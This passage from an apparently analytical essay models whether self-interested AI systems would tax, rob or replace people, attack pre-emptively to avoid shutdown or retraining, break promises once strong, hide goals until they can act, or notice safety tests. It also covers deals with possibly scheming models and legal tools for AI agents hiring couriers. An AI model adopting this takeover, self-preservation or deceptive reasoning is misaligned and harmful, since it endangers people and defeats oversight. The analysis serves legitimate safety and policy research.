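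Thompson suggests that the AI might also limit itself, for example with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, to encourage people to produce more. But nobody can punish the AI for breaking these limits, so it will keep to them only while the extra revenue later is worth more than what it could take today.

He accepts that the same logic applies to a slave-owner. A patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them, and he argues that its self-interest would protect them from gratuitous cruelty. But self-interest would not stop the AI from using cruelty that benefited it. For example, it would have reason to beat people if this made them work harder without shortening their working lives.

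Slavery also weakens the argument about unmade goods, because people can withhold their work only if the AI can't force them to do it. Thompson's one-off game doesn't include forced labour. It also ends when people deliver the zinc, so the AI can't take back its payment. Outside the game, an AI could take back machines, though not food that people had already eaten. And the argument applies only to goods people have yet to make, so an AI could still seize existing mines, farms and power stations.

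### When replacing people pays

In these games, the AI can't remove people and use their land, metals and energy itself. Suppose it could do so at a one-time cost of K, which covers the fight and the new machines, and would then make R in every period. Replacing people is worth R / (1 − δ) − K, so it beats taxing them when

R − T > (1 − δ)K

The table adds this option to the earlier numbers, using illustrative values of 55 for R and 200 for K. This extension isn't part of Thompson's paper.

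| δ | Steal everything | Tax people | Replace people | Best for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | −90 | Steal |
| 0.8 | 140 | 200 | 75 | Tax |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | 350 | Tax |
| 0.95 | 290 | 800 | 900 | Replace |
| 0.99 | 1,090 | 4,000 | 5,300 | Replace |

The AI taxes people only if δ, its patience, is between about 0.67 and 0.925. A less patient AI robs them, and a more patient one replaces them, because the one-time cost of replacing them matters little next to a long stream of extra income. So the long lifespan that Thompson finds reassuring becomes a danger once the AI can replace people.

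If R is no higher than T, replacing people never pays. Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why a powerful AI would still value what people produce. But people also use land and energy to live, and a machine might make more from those resources than people could pay in tax. As machines get cheaper and better, R rises and K falls, so the AI's restraint can end even if people do nothing to provoke it.

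Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing people have. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might still harm people through side effects such as pollution, and that people might be able to bribe it to stop. It is hard to see what they could offer it, since by assumption they have nothing it wants.

### Peace through small trades

Salib and Goldstein focus mainly on AI systems that people can't reliably control but that aren't sure to win a fight. In their model, humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. For AIs, it means anything that permanently stops people from getting in their way. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides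 attack, because each does better by attacking whatever the other does.

Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, because the law already lets its owner delete or retrain it, and it expects the owner to do so if their goals differ. Salib and Goldstein also considered giving AIs a basic right not to be deleted, while still letting people exploit them. This could work with the payoffs above, but not if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI would then need at least 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, leaving people with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. People would also be tempted to repeal a right that only disadvantages them.

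The two sides also can't sign a contract not to attack, because if one destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already do. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked, and courts could enforce a deal of that size. Without property rights, somebody could take the computing power away, and without the right to sue, people could bargain by threatening to destroy the AI.

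Each small trade gives each side 3, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that, in general, including it would only require more trades. But an endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next. That reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994, and below this no number of trades is enough. If the two sides trade every day, the yearly discount factor must be at least about 0.8, which seems achievable. If they trade once a month, it must be at least about 0.993, which is much harder to meet.

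Peace also requires that neither side knows which trade will be the last. Even when trade is worth more than attacking, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would signal that people intend to cooperate.

There is evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But people have other reasons to dislike violence, and trade may have worked partly by strengthening those. An AI that cares only about its own goal would respond only to the profits.

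Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal would fail with an AI that could defeat people while losing almost nothing, or that had nothing to gain from them. It could also fail if the AI was short of energy, because the AI would do better to seize the power stations than to leave people the energy they need to survive. An AI that was short of computer chips, which people can live without, would have more reason to hire people.

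The rights could make things worse if an AI used its earnings to become strong enough to win. Salib and Goldstein would therefore withhold rights to reproduce, self-improve or keep activities private, and would make the other rights conditional on the AI not using its wealth to become more dangerous. They still expect rights to reduce the risk overall, because in their model an AI without rights attacks as soon as it can. If an AI without rights would instead stay under human control for years, giving it property would be much riskier.

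### Would most AIs obey a fair law?

Matthew Barnett, who supports the proposal, argues that the vast majority of AIs would have good reason to act within a well-designed legal system, even if they didn't share human goals. For example, an AI of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips could buy or make them openly if it can own property. If it steals, people may shut it down, and then it makes no more paperclips. An AI that valued theft for its own sake would still steal, but Barnett expects such goals to be rare.

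One critic replied that an AI that owned property might end up with even more paperclips if it also secretly released a pandemic. In the critic's example, an AI could double its wealth if certain people fell ill and died, with a 40% chance of getting caught. If it lost everything when caught, it would still gain 20% on average, and the law would have to catch it more than half the time to deter it.

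The critic also thinks most people never consider such crimes, because they care about fitting in. Most people can police the few who lack this motive, perhaps 1%, but if nearly all AIs lack it, the AIs that do the policing may lack it too.

Barnett gives more credit to institutions. He thinks people mostly avoid cheating because societies have made it unprofitable, and that laws could do the same for AIs. He argues that in the near future, an AI that started a pandemic would also suffer from the resulting recession and human retaliation, but that later people would have too little influence to be worth attacking, much as hunter-gatherers rarely get in anyone's way today. This comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because hunter-gatherers lost much of their land to farmers and settlers who wanted to use it. Hume wrote that superiority over the Indians had tempted Europeans to throw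 off all restraints of justice in dealing with them.

Barnett has a better argument for the long run. People protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and AIs might similarly protect weaker agents because they expect stronger AIs to overtake them. That expectation could restrain an AI even if people couldn't. But the AIs could agree to protect each other and leave people out, and one that expected to remain the strongest wouldn't need the agreement.

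### Promises made while weak

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss a much larger bargain in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A young AI that people could still shut down asks them to let it grow into a superintelligence, and promises in return to spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future that people would consider wonderful. They advise people to refuse, because a superintelligence would have to give up a great deal to keep the promise and nobody could punish it for breaking it.

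Some people would keep their word even if they were strong enough to take what they wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to an evolutionary shortcut. Keeping promises helps people who will need partners again, but the benefits are distant, and a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than one that applied only when reputation was at stake. They doubt that training an AI would happen to produce the same shortcut. They allow that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep deals, which fits with GPT-5.6 Sol paying refunds that probably brought it no sales. They expect such habits to fail in a superintelligence, but nobody has been able to test this.

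Even if an AI could bind its future self, people would still have to distinguish it from one that was lying or mistaken. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their position to that of someone considering a used car priced at $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to her and a broken one is worth nothing, so she should buy only if the car has at least an 80% chance of working. The salesman's word doesn't help, because a dishonest salesman would say the same thing.

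Programs that can read each other's code can avoid this problem. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, designed a program called FairBot that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. They showed that two FairBots will cooperate, even if written in different programming languages. Two superintelligences might make deals in a similar way. But people can't read an AI's mind well enough to do this, let alone predict the mind it will have later.

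The argument is strongest against a bargain in which people give up their power now and the AI delivers its side later. But in the trades that Salib and Goldstein propose, people can get the vaccine at about the same time as the AI gets its computing power, and the AI keeps trading because it wants the next deal. Similarly, Thompson's ruler leaves people something because it wants to tax them again, whether or not it promised to leave them anything. These are good answers as long as the AI gains more from people than it could by replacing them. Once that stops being true, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an old promise gives a purely self-interested AI no reason to spare people.

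An AI might also keep its word because it wasn't sure it had won. Developers often test models in simulations without telling them, so an AI that seemed to have escaped punishment might suspect another test. This could restrain it for a while, but a superintelligence would probably find ways to tell whether it was being tested.

### A growing gap in power

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. They write that, for the Europeans, this was the last round of the game. Unlike an agent on its last job, a superintelligence has a very long future, but nobody can punish it later for what it does today. So patience, which helps keep an ordinary agent honest, doesn't protect people from a superintelligence.

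People who see this coming may attack before the last round. Suppose, using Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, that people expect the AI to take everything after N more trades. They get 3N if they wait, or 5,000 if they attack now and the AI doesn't attack at the same time. Waiting is better only if N is at least 1,667, or about four and a half years of daily trades. An AI that expects people to attack has its own reason to strike before they do. Until it strikes, people can learn little from its good behaviour, because an AI waiting for its chance would also behave well.

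Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, and mention the First World War as another possible case. They believe contract rights avoid the trap because both sides gain from trade. But people can rely on those rights only if they believe the AI will still prefer trade once it is much stronger.

A wider gap in power also worsens the peace terms people can get. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peace that gives them more than that. If instead the AI has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, the AI can expect about 98% from fighting and people about 1%. Both sides would still prefer a deal to war, but the deal would leave people only between 1% and 2%.

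Limiting how fast AIs gain power can delay the point at which they are strong enough to take rather than trade, which is one reason to deny them a right to improve themselves. Several AIs of similar strength might also keep each other in check, but they would need a reason to defend people as well as themselves.

### Deals with AI systems

In 2025 and 2026, some AI safety researchers discussed making deals with AIs while people are still in a strong position. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a field of a few dozen people who would offer money or computing power to an AI that may be hiding its goals, in return for honest work or evidence of its own misconduct. The philosopher Will MacAskill has argued that a misaligned AI might prefer such a deal to trying to take over. An AI has the most reason to accept when its takeover attempt would be unlikely to succeed.

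In these deals, the AI is in the position of the parcel courier, because it confesses first and the developer then decides whether to pay. Peter Salib thinks confessing could be a bad bargain for the AI even if the developer pays, because the confession may lead the developer to retrain the model or not release it. Developers also have a reputation problem, because they often deceive models in tests. Alexa Pan, who studies deals at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects AIs to be wary of their offers.

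Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton propose that developers adopt formal honesty policies. Developers would mark genuine offers with an "honest" tag and compensate models they had deceived in safety tests. The tag would be credible only if developers never used it falsely, even when a lie would make a test more informative. Yudkowsky and Soares also want people to keep their promises to AIs, although they don't expect a superintelligence to keep its own. They object to users who promised ChatGPT $2,000 for a better answer and never intended to pay.

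Transformer reports one experiment in which researchers did pay. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop lying to experimenters if it could object to tasks it didn't want to do. In one version, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes the model chose if it objected. It took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to bring its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The model may have cared more about having someone to object to than about the payment. Claude 3 Opus is an old model, and newer ones may respond differently.

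A badly designed offer could encourage the behaviour it was meant to expose. If a developer paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a model could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. A deal with one running copy of a model also may not bind the other copies or a later version. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. A deal that both sides complete within one conversation avoids this problem, but it can't secure good behaviour from a stronger model that doesn't exist yet.

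## Can law and payment rules supply the incentive that reputation does not?

No court could punish an AI strong enough to take whatever it wants, but today's agents are far weaker. They hire through websites, pay through banks and work for operators, most of whom have addresses and bank accounts. The law can therefore penalize nonpayment even when other couriers never hear about it.

### How large a penalty has to be

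Suppose an agent gains g by withholding a wage, and with probability q it later has to pay a penalty F. The threat deters an agent that cares only about its own gain when

qF ≥ g

In the parcel pickup, the agent gains $40 (g) by not paying the courier. If an unpaid courier has a 5% chance of a successful claim, the penalty must be at least $800, including the $40 wage, to deter nonpayment. A court order to pay only the wage would not deter it unless every unpaid courier claimed successfully.

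A 5% chance isn't unusually low, because a claim can fail at several stages. If a quarter of unpaid couriers make a claim, half of those can identify the operator, 80% of those win, and half of the winners collect, then 5% of unpaid couriers collect. Delay weakens the threat further. If the case takes a year and the agent's monthly δ is 0.95, the $800 has to rise to about $1,480.

Reputation can do part of the work. If an agent expects to lose qF each time it defaults, the condition for the monthly pickup becomes

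v − w ≥ (1 − δp)(v − qF)

If δ is 0.9 and p is 0.55, the informed share on Mechanical Turk, reputation alone doesn't protect a $40 wage, but reputation combined with an expected penalty of about $30 does. If the chance of paying the penalty is 5%, F can therefore fall from $800 to about $600.

Lawmakers can't set F at $10,000 to be safe, because courts also punish honest agents by mistake. Suppose 1% of honest jobs end in a wrongful penalty, perhaps because a payment record went missing. Defaulting then raises the chance of a penalty only from 1% to 5%, so the penalty has to be $1,000 to deter it, and an honest agent expects to lose $10 a job to mistakes, which is its whole margin. Larger penalties also make concealment more valuable. If the penalty is $800, an agent that could cut its chance of paying it from 5% to 1%, say by picking couriers who rarely complain, would save $32 on each default.

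### Agents with nothing to lose

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that can't pay everything a court finds they owe, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. In his model of accidents, those whose assets are less than the harm they might cause may take too little care, because they can't lose more than they have.

The same limit applies to deliberate default. An agent can't lose more than its assets, whatever the court orders. If it has $100 and a 5% chance of being made to pay, it expects to lose at most $5 by keeping the courier's $40, and if its account is empty, it expects to lose nothing.

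An AI agent is almost completely judgment-proof, meaning that someone who sues it and wins can collect almost nothing from it. As JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* points out, it has no legal identity, so any money it handles legally belongs to someone else. It can also transfer that money after it defaults and before a court rules. Property rights of the kind Salib and Goldstein propose would at least let an agent own something that a court could seize. A court might order someone to switch the agent off, but that prospect may not deter an agent that has already finished its only task.

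*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates defendants who can't pay from defendants nobody can find, two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. The difference matters here because a higher penalty can make up for a low chance of finding the agent, but it doesn't help if the agent has no money to pay it.

One remedy is to require parties to show, before they start an activity, that they can pay for harm they cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can improve decisions about whether to take up a risky activity and how carefully to do it. They can also shut out people with few assets who would have done no harm. Compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, and less careful if it can't.

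Insurance suits accidents better than unpaid wages, because insurers rarely cover a customer who deliberately refuses to pay a bill. It would help a courier who falls on the depot steps more than one who never receives the $40 owed. A stake addresses nonpayment more directly.

### Making the operator pay

Another remedy is to hold the operator liable for what its agent owes. The operator keeps the gain from a default and usually has more money than a court could find in the agent's account.

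Liability can lead an operator to fix even unintended mistakes. Suppose its agent hires 1,000 couriers a month, loses the record of 20 bookings, and so doesn't pay for those jobs. If all 20 couriers recover their $40 and another $40 in compensation, the fault costs the operator $800 a month more than paying on time would have, and it will spend up to that much on a better memory system. If only one of the 20 recovers anything, the operator pays $80 instead of the $800 it owed, so it is $720 better off and has a reason to leave the fault alone.

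Liability for unpaid wages needn't depend on what the operator intended, because the money is owed either way. Liability for injuries and crimes is harder to establish. JURIST notes that blame usually depends on what a defendant meant to happen or should have foreseen, and that an agent with a broad goal can issue an unlawful instruction that its operator never wrote and could not have predicted. Strict liability, which ignores fault, would cover such cases, but it would also make some careful operators pay for harm they couldn't have prevented.

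All this assumes that the courier can find the operator. The public task records on RentAHuman give an account ID and a display name, which don't identify the person she would sue. Payments there run over ordinary card and bank networks, according to JURIST, so some company in the chain probably knows who paid. Getting the name might take a court order, which few people would seek over $40. If the agent pays from an anonymous crypto wallet, there may be no record of the operator's name.

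Suing an operator abroad costs even more, because a courier who wins at home may have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. An operator can also run its agents through a company that pays out its earnings every week, then close the company when claims arrive, so that the company is as judgment-proof as the agent.

A marketplace is easier to find than most of the operators who use it. If it had to pay what an operator owed but couldn't or wouldn't pay, it would have a reason to check operators' identities and collect deposits from them. Honest operators would pay some of that cost through higher fees.

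Even a large firm with a known address may face little risk for a while, and as long as q is close to zero, the size of the penalty in the statute hardly matters. Spain passed a law in 2021 that made food couriers employees, but EUobserver reports that Glovo, the largest delivery company there, kept hiring riders as self-employed. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers, but how will platforms react?* found that a year after the law took effect, the authorities had enforced no penalties against the company it studied, and that the company's operational changes had left its riders as subordinate as before. Fines began to put pressure on that company only later.

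### Locking up the money

Courts are slow and the sums are small, so payment rules may protect a courier better than liability does. Escrow, which RentAHuman already uses, holds the agent's $40 before the courier sets off, so the agent can't keep the money just by not paying, though it can still claim that she did the job badly.

If the agent judges the work and gets its money back by rejecting it, a false rejection earns the agent the same $40 that not paying did. Suppose instead that a neutral reviewer decides, charges the loser $6, and wrongly sides with the agent 10% of the time. If every courier disputes a false rejection, the agent gains $40 one time in ten and pays the fee the other nine, so it loses an average of $1.40 per false rejection. But if one courier in ten doesn't dispute, the agent gains an average of $2.74.

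The platform can close that gap by changing who has to act. It could send the money to the courier after three days unless the agent opens a dispute, and have the reviewer examine every dispute whether or not she responds. This would also protect a courier whose agent has forgotten her or shut down. But some couriers might send a faked photo and hope the agent doesn't check. And if the reviewer is itself an AI system running the agent's model, it may repeat the agent's mistakes.

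Escrow protects only the payment for the job. If the courier breaks her ankle on the way, the $40 won't cover the hospital bill. If the agent cancels after she sets off, she loses her time and fares unless the rules give her a cancellation fee. Escrow may also increase surveillance, since a platform that releases money on proof of completion has a reason to collect photos and location data.

It also doesn't reveal what a job is for. JURIST describes how an agent could have someone followed without any worker knowing. One worker notes when a person leaves a building in the morning, another photographs an address the person visits in the afternoon, and a third records which car is parked outside a third address at night. Each is paid promptly for an errand that looks harmless, and only the agent and whoever instructed it know how the errands fit together.

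Payment rules also exclude people. The JURIST commentary reports that its author signed up from Iran and got a message from the site that paid tasks weren't available there.

### Who the employer is

Employees usually have stronger rights than people who sell their services job by job, so it matters whether the courier is an employee and, if so, whose. An agent isn't a legal person, so the contract must be with someone else. JURIST lists the developer, the company that owns the account and the platform as candidates, but leaves the question open. The account owner seems the natural choice when the agent hires people for the owner's business.

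Courts disagree about when gig workers are employees. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. An Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026, and France's top court reversed its position in 2025 after Uber changed its app. JURIST argues that the more exactly an AI agent specifies a task, the stronger the case for employment. But exact instructions for one errand that a courier was free to refuse are weaker evidence of employment than control over a driver's whole working day.

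### The European directives

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or the Platform Work Directive, gives couriers and other platform workers several rights. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a courier's account. If an automated system refuses to pay her, the platform must give its reasons in writing by the day the refusal takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. The rules on reasons and review exclude some self-employed people who sell to consumers. Courts can order the platform to disclose evidence. The platform must also give workers a way to contact each other privately, which could raise the informed share p.

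If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a person's work, the law presumes that the person is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

These duties fall only on platforms. To count as a platform under the directive, a business must organise people's paid work at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor the workers or make decisions about them. A site that only lists offers doesn't qualify. RentAHuman also handles payments, but it is unclear whether its software does enough monitoring or decision-making to qualify. Either way, someone whose agent uses such a site to have one parcel fetched is a customer and has no duties under the directive.

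But an operator can itself be a platform. Suppose a delivery firm takes orders through an app, and its agent recruits the couriers, sets their pay and checks their proof of delivery. The firm seems to meet the whole definition, so the agent couldn't close a courier's account on its own. Basing the firm outside the EU wouldn't change this, because the directive applies to platform work done in the EU wherever the platform is established.

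Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), which cites a count by EUobserver. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany, hadn't even published a draft. Until a country passes its law, a courier there generally can't invoke the directive against a private platform. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late governments, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delays over a different directive, but the risk of a fine evidently didn't get most governments to meet this deadline.

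The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even if nobody proves negligence. The developer, who is usually easier to find than an operator, could therefore be liable. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss. A courier may have a claim under this directive if a defect in the agent leads it to send her up dangerous steps and she is hurt, but not if the agent keeps her $40.

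### California's law on dismissal

California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision with the data behind the system's output or other supporting information, such as personnel files or interviews. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system, and name a person to contact.

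The penalty is $500 per violation. If an employer has a 5% chance of paying it, the expected penalty is $25, which deters the employer from skipping the human check only if the check would cost less than that. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which makes the threat larger. Once they show that the employer used such a system in a dismissal, the employer has to prove that it complied. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* adds that employees get no separate right to sue under the law, though some may try to enforce it through another state statute.

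A company can't avoid the law by putting an AI in charge. The definition of an employer includes anyone who controls pay, hours or working conditions "directly or indirectly, or through an agent or any other person". An employer's duties to Luna's staff would fall on Andon Labs, which formally employs them.

The parcel courier is much less likely to benefit. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the law protects employees, whereas a bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would also have covered independent contractors. An earlier draft of SB 947 itself restricted "deactivation", the closing of a worker's account, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026). The final text uses the word only in a clause about the burden of proof. If the courier could show that she was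 an employee, she would gain protection from dismissal, and her employer could not legally use automated systems to break other labour laws, including those on wages.

### Agents that obey the law themselves

Every rule so far leaves a self-interested agent free to break the law when it expects no penalty. Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed in 2025 that developers should build agents to obey the law. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the proposal, an agent should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit the people it works for.

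The proposal draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. It developed on the assumption that a human agent must obey the law whatever her employer tells her, and is accountable if she doesn't. A human dispatcher told to cheat couriers can refuse, and has some reason to. If software has no such duty, its operator can profit from harm that a human employee might have refused to do.

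An agent that reliably obeyed the law would pay the courier even if it was on its last job, used an anonymous account and had no assets for a court to seize. But building such an agent depends on solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Someone has to train the agent to obey the law even when it would gain by breaking it, and then check whether the training worked. Hanson hoped that people who relied on law wouldn't need to care much what robots want, but this proposal requires robots that want to obey the law.

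Obeying the law may still be an easier aim to train than caring about people. Laws are public, and people who disagree about morality can mostly agree that an agent shouldn't steal wages. But knowing the law isn't enough. In the vending simulations, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal and later in the same run considered proposing it under another name.

A law-abiding agent could also treat people badly where the law has gaps. It could offer a courier $26 for a $50 job wherever that is legal, and it might not know whether she was an employee when courts disagree. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI systems do them with superhuman speed or at enormous scale. It adds that legal ideas such as intent are hard to apply to AI. For both reasons, the law might not cover the errands that together amount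 to following someone.

Developers need an incentive to build law-abiding agents. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) recalls an earlier prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless they could credibly be made safe, and notes that it hasn't come true. If customers won't insist on law-abiding agents, governments could make developers liable for selling agents that break the law. Developers are easier to find than most operators, and the largest can pay. To deter them, the expected penalty would have to exceed what they earn from operators who prefer agents that break the law.
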